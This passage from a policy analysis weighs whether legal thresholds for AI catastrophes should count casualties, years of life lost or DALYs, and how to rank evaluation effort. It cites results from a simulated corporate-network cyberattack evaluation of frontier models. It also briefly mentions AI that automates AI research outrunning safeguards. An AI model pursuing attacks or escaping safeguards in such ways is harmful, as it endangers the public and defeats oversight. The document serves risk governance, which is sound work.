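| Attack seriously injures 60 people, kills nobody | Yes (60) | No (0) | No (480) |
| Attack kills 12 people aged 25, injures 35 | No (47) | No (769) | Yes (1,049) |
| Iberian blackout in Spain, central estimate of excess deaths | Yes (167) | Yes (about 2,670) | Yes (at least 2,670) |

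The casualty count and the YLL threshold agree in only two of the five cases, with both met in one and neither met in the other. The cases were deliberately chosen to be close to the limits. A pandemic that killed a million people would exceed all of those limits.

Stix and colleagues mention another option, scoring each affected person from 0 to 1 by how badly their health suffered. If a death scores 1 at any age, the result is a graded casualty count. The fourth case would score 12 for the deaths and 7 for the injuries, or 19 in total. This method counts a serious injury as less than a death without considering age, but somebody has to score every injury.

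The next table rates the four designs on the practical tests that a legal threshold has to pass.

| Test | Casualty count | YLL | DALYs | Casualty trigger with years reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can assessors forecast it before release? | Poorly | More poorly, because they also need ages | Worst, because they also need the length of illness | Poorly |
| Can officials check it within 15 days? | Yes, if they can identify the victims | Yes, if they also know the ages | No | Yes, if they can identify the victims |
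| Can lawmakers defend it as equal treatment? | Yes | With difficulty | With difficulty | Yes |
| Does it cover different kinds of harm? | Deaths and serious injuries | Deaths only | Deaths, injuries and illness | Deaths and serious injuries |
| Can it withstand a developer's arguments? | Fairly well | Only with a fixed life table | Poorly | Fairly well |

### Forecasting before release

Before a company releases a model, nobody knows how many people an attack using it would hurt. The evidence is thinnest for biological attacks. Sophisticated modern ones have hardly ever happened, so Anterola and colleagues have no outcomes to check an estimate against.

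A forecast in YLL needs the victims' ages as well as the number of deaths. Without an outbreak to study, an assessor could only use a default number of years per death. If a regulator set that default at 20 for every kind of attack, a threshold of 1,000 YLL would be equivalent to a threshold of 50 deaths. Counting years adds information to a forecast only when the assessor knows who the victims are likely to be, for instance because a model is good at breaking into software that only schools use.

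When deciding whether to release a model, a company mostly looks at what the model can do. Koessler and colleagues think it should, because risk estimates are still unreliable. They recommend setting a risk threshold, working out which capabilities would push the risk above it, and basing decisions mainly on tests for those capabilities.

Anterola and colleagues propose a test of this kind for cyberattacks. A model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network, in a fixed number of trials with a fixed computing budget. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the attack in 2 of 10 trials and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. None of the earlier models they list finished it. They say the test would stand even if their dollar estimates changed, and it would also stand if someone redid those estimates in deaths or years of life lost.

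The unit therefore matters less for the release decision than the legal debate suggests. It matters more when an official has to judge whether a particular risk is catastrophic. Anthropic's draft bill would give outside evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk. In that time, they might be able to judge whether an attack could hurt more than 50 people. Judging whether it would cause the loss of 1,000 years of life is harder, because most estimates would rest on guesses about both the number of deaths and the victims' ages.

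### Checking the number afterwards

After an attack with identifiable victims, years of life lost are nearly as easy to check as a death count. Death certificates record ages, and an official with a life table can do the sum in minutes. The 15 days that California gives developers to report some incidents would be enough time to calculate it.

DALYs are different because most of the years they count are in the future. Two weeks after an attack, doctors often can't say whether an injury will last one year or forty. In the case with 35 injured people, the injuries add 7 DALYs if they last one year each and 280 if they last forty. The total is 776 or 1,049, and it could take a decade to learn whether the attack legally counts as a catastrophe.

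All four designs are hard to apply when victims are hard to identify. Konstantinoudis and Riou's estimate of deaths in the Iberian blackout, published the year after it happened, ranged from 28 to 300. At 16 years per death, that is about 450 to 4,800 YLL. This range is wider than the difference between units, and it includes both the present casualty limit and a limit of 1,000 years.

Lawmakers can settle some of this in advance. Raman and colleagues describe two ways to compare an uncertain measurement of a model's dangerous capabilities with a threshold. An evaluator can check whether the average estimate falls below the threshold, or whether the upper end of the confidence interval does. The second rule is more cautious, and they generally favour a margin of safety. Either rule would count the blackout as a catastrophe, but a developer's lawyers would point to the figure of 28. Specifying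 in the statute which end of the range counts would do more to prevent that dispute than changing the unit.

### Equal treatment

A casualty count is the easiest design to defend against a charge of discrimination because it ignores age. A limit in years of life lost would give care home residents less protection than young people, and American agencies have twice retreated from valuing lives differently by age. A company facing an emergency order would have a strong incentive to challenge such a limit as discriminatory.

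DALYs have this problem with injuries as well as deaths. A permanent injury to a 25-year-old lasts longer than the same injury to a 75-year-old, so it counts for more.

Still, 40 dead pupils fall short of California's definition, which is hard to accept. Lawmakers could change that by lowering the threshold, without counting years of life. A threshold of more than 25 casualties would cover both the school and the care home. Lawmakers could also set a lower threshold for particular places. According to Koessler and colleagues, American oil and gas facilities already face stricter risk thresholds near schools, hospitals and prisons, where people are especially vulnerable. A similar rule for AI would protect pupils better without reducing protection for patients.

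### Arguments a developer could make

Under any threshold design, a company can dispute whether its model played a material part, whether the harm came from a single incident, and which injuries were serious. If the limit is in years of life lost, the company could also argue that the victims were already ill, that some would have died within weeks, or that the wrong edition of the life table was used. Among the Hungarian COVID-19 deaths that Ferenci studied, 56 deaths would add up to 1,000 years with the GBD table, but it would take more than 400 with a cut-off at age 70.

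Most of these arguments favour the company. Nobody can prove how long a particular victim would have lived, and evidence of frailty is easy to find in a care home. A law could prevent the dispute by naming one life table and forbidding adjustments for illness. But then residents with five years left would count as having lost ten, and the company could fairly complain.

Forecasts leave even more room for argument. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds give companies an incentive to produce low estimates, and that uncertainty makes the risk easy to understate. For example, Anterola and colleagues estimate the chance that an attack on a corporate network succeeds in two ways, and get 0.60 from simulated attacks and 0.084 by multiplying the chances of each step. They report the sevenfold gap as an unsolved problem, but a company in the same position could publish only the lower number.

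Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators verify the estimates, or that companies have different assessors estimate different steps without seeing the whole. For a calculation in years, one team could estimate the number of deaths and another the ages of the dead, so that neither could steer the total towards a known limit. It would also help if companies didn't choose the unit or the limit. In a survey of AI experts that Raman and colleagues cite, between 51% and 78% agreed that third parties should set such thresholds.

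### The best case for each unit

The main strength of a death count is that anyone can audit it. A journalist or a bereaved family can check the total against a list of names without choosing a life table or a discount rate. Each death counts as one, so no official has to rank the victims. Regulators in aviation, shipping and nuclear power also commonly state risk limits in deaths, so an AI limit in deaths can be compared with theirs. Nobody has comparable experience with limits set in years of life lost.

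One advantage of counting years of life is that they record how much life the victims lost, which a count of deaths leaves out. The public seems to care about this, judging by Cropper and colleagues' survey. A report of an attack on a school that gives only "40 dead" omits the victims' ages, which nearly everyone would want to know.

Years of life lost can also include harm that doesn't produce identifiable deaths. Suppose an attacker uses an AI model to plan a chemical release that shortens 100,000 lives by a week each. That adds up to about 1,900 years, more than would be lost if 25 pupils died, but investigators may be unable to attribute any individual death to the release. An assessor using DALYs could also count the months of illness. Britain values the harm from air pollution in healthy years lost for much the same reason.

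Most of these advantages would remain if the law kept casualties as the trigger and also required reports of years of life lost (YLL). This would add little work, because a developer or official who reports deaths can report the victims' ages in bands at the same time. A standard table, applied the same way to every incident and never adjusted for illness, would then give the YLL. A company would gain little by disputing the figure if no legal duty depended on it.

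Under that design, years of life lost would be reported only after a catastrophe, so they would never be reported for the school attack. Reporting has to start below the catastrophe threshold. California already requires reports of some incidents with a single casualty, including injuries caused by a loss of control. If those reports gave ages, the loss of 2,960 years would be on record even though the attack fell short of the statutory definition, and legislators could see whether the limit of 50 was excluding cases that mattered.

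### Ranking where to spend evaluation effort

Choosing which dangers to test a model for is easier than writing a legal trigger. A trigger gives a yes-or-no result that may halt a product, while an assessor can divide evaluation time between several risks and change the split next quarter, so a rough ranking is good enough. The ranking also doesn't determine anyone's legal protection, which weakens the objection from equal treatment.

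For this purpose years are more useful than they are in a trigger. Suppose a team has time for one set of tests. One would look for the ability to disrupt hospitals, a harm that the team expects to kill 90 people a year who have 10 years left each, or 900 YLL. The other would look for help in making a pathogen whose victims would lose 45 years each, like those of the 2009 influenza in the American estimate. The order depends on how many deaths the team expects from the pathogen:

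- below 20 a year, hospitals come first in deaths and in years;
- between 20 and 90, hospitals come first in deaths and the pathogen in years;
- above 90, the pathogen comes first in both.

The choice of unit matters only in the middle range, which spans a factor of four and a half. That is small compared with the uncertainty about how many people an engineered pathogen would kill. A team could work out both rankings in an afternoon and debate only the pairs whose order differs between them.

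Leaving out illness could distort the ranking more. In the COVID-19 illustration with one death per 1,000 cases, ill health caused 69% of the lost quality-adjusted life years. A team that ranked pathogens by deaths or YLL would neglect a pathogen that disabled many people but killed few. DALYs are too uncertain to serve as a trigger, but a range, such as 500 to 2,000 healthy years lost, can still move a risk up a list.

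Severity bands can also help. Raman and colleagues suggest scales with steps such as 0 to 10 deaths and 11 to 100 deaths. The school attack and the care home attack fall in the same band, so there is no need to decide which is worse. Bands would be too coarse to compare two similar attacks, but the lost detail probably doesn't matter for dividing up a testing budget.

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that numerical scores can create "a false sense of precision", especially when people use them to compare different domains or allocate resources. Koessler and colleagues recommend a common unit for exactly those uses. The two positions are compatible if an assessor reports deaths, years of life lost and dollars separately, with ranges, and doesn't merge them using a value of a statistical life (VSL). A merged score could rank the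 $50 billion of extra low-level cybercrime above a plausible attack on a hospital without showing that the ranking depends on the dollar value assigned to a life.

Some risks would have no entry in any of the columns. Ziosi and colleagues give discrimination and harm to human rights as examples that are hard to capture in clear estimates. Anterola and colleagues had the same difficulty with AI systems that automate AI research, which are dangerous because faster progress could outrun every safeguard. They gave up on estimating the harm and proposed instead that companies act if a model makes AI progress at least five times faster than its earlier trend for three months. They calculated that Claude Mythos Preview reached about 2.7 times. A team that ranked its work only by expected deaths or years of life lost would spend no time on this risk, so it has to set aside some of its budget before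 ranking.
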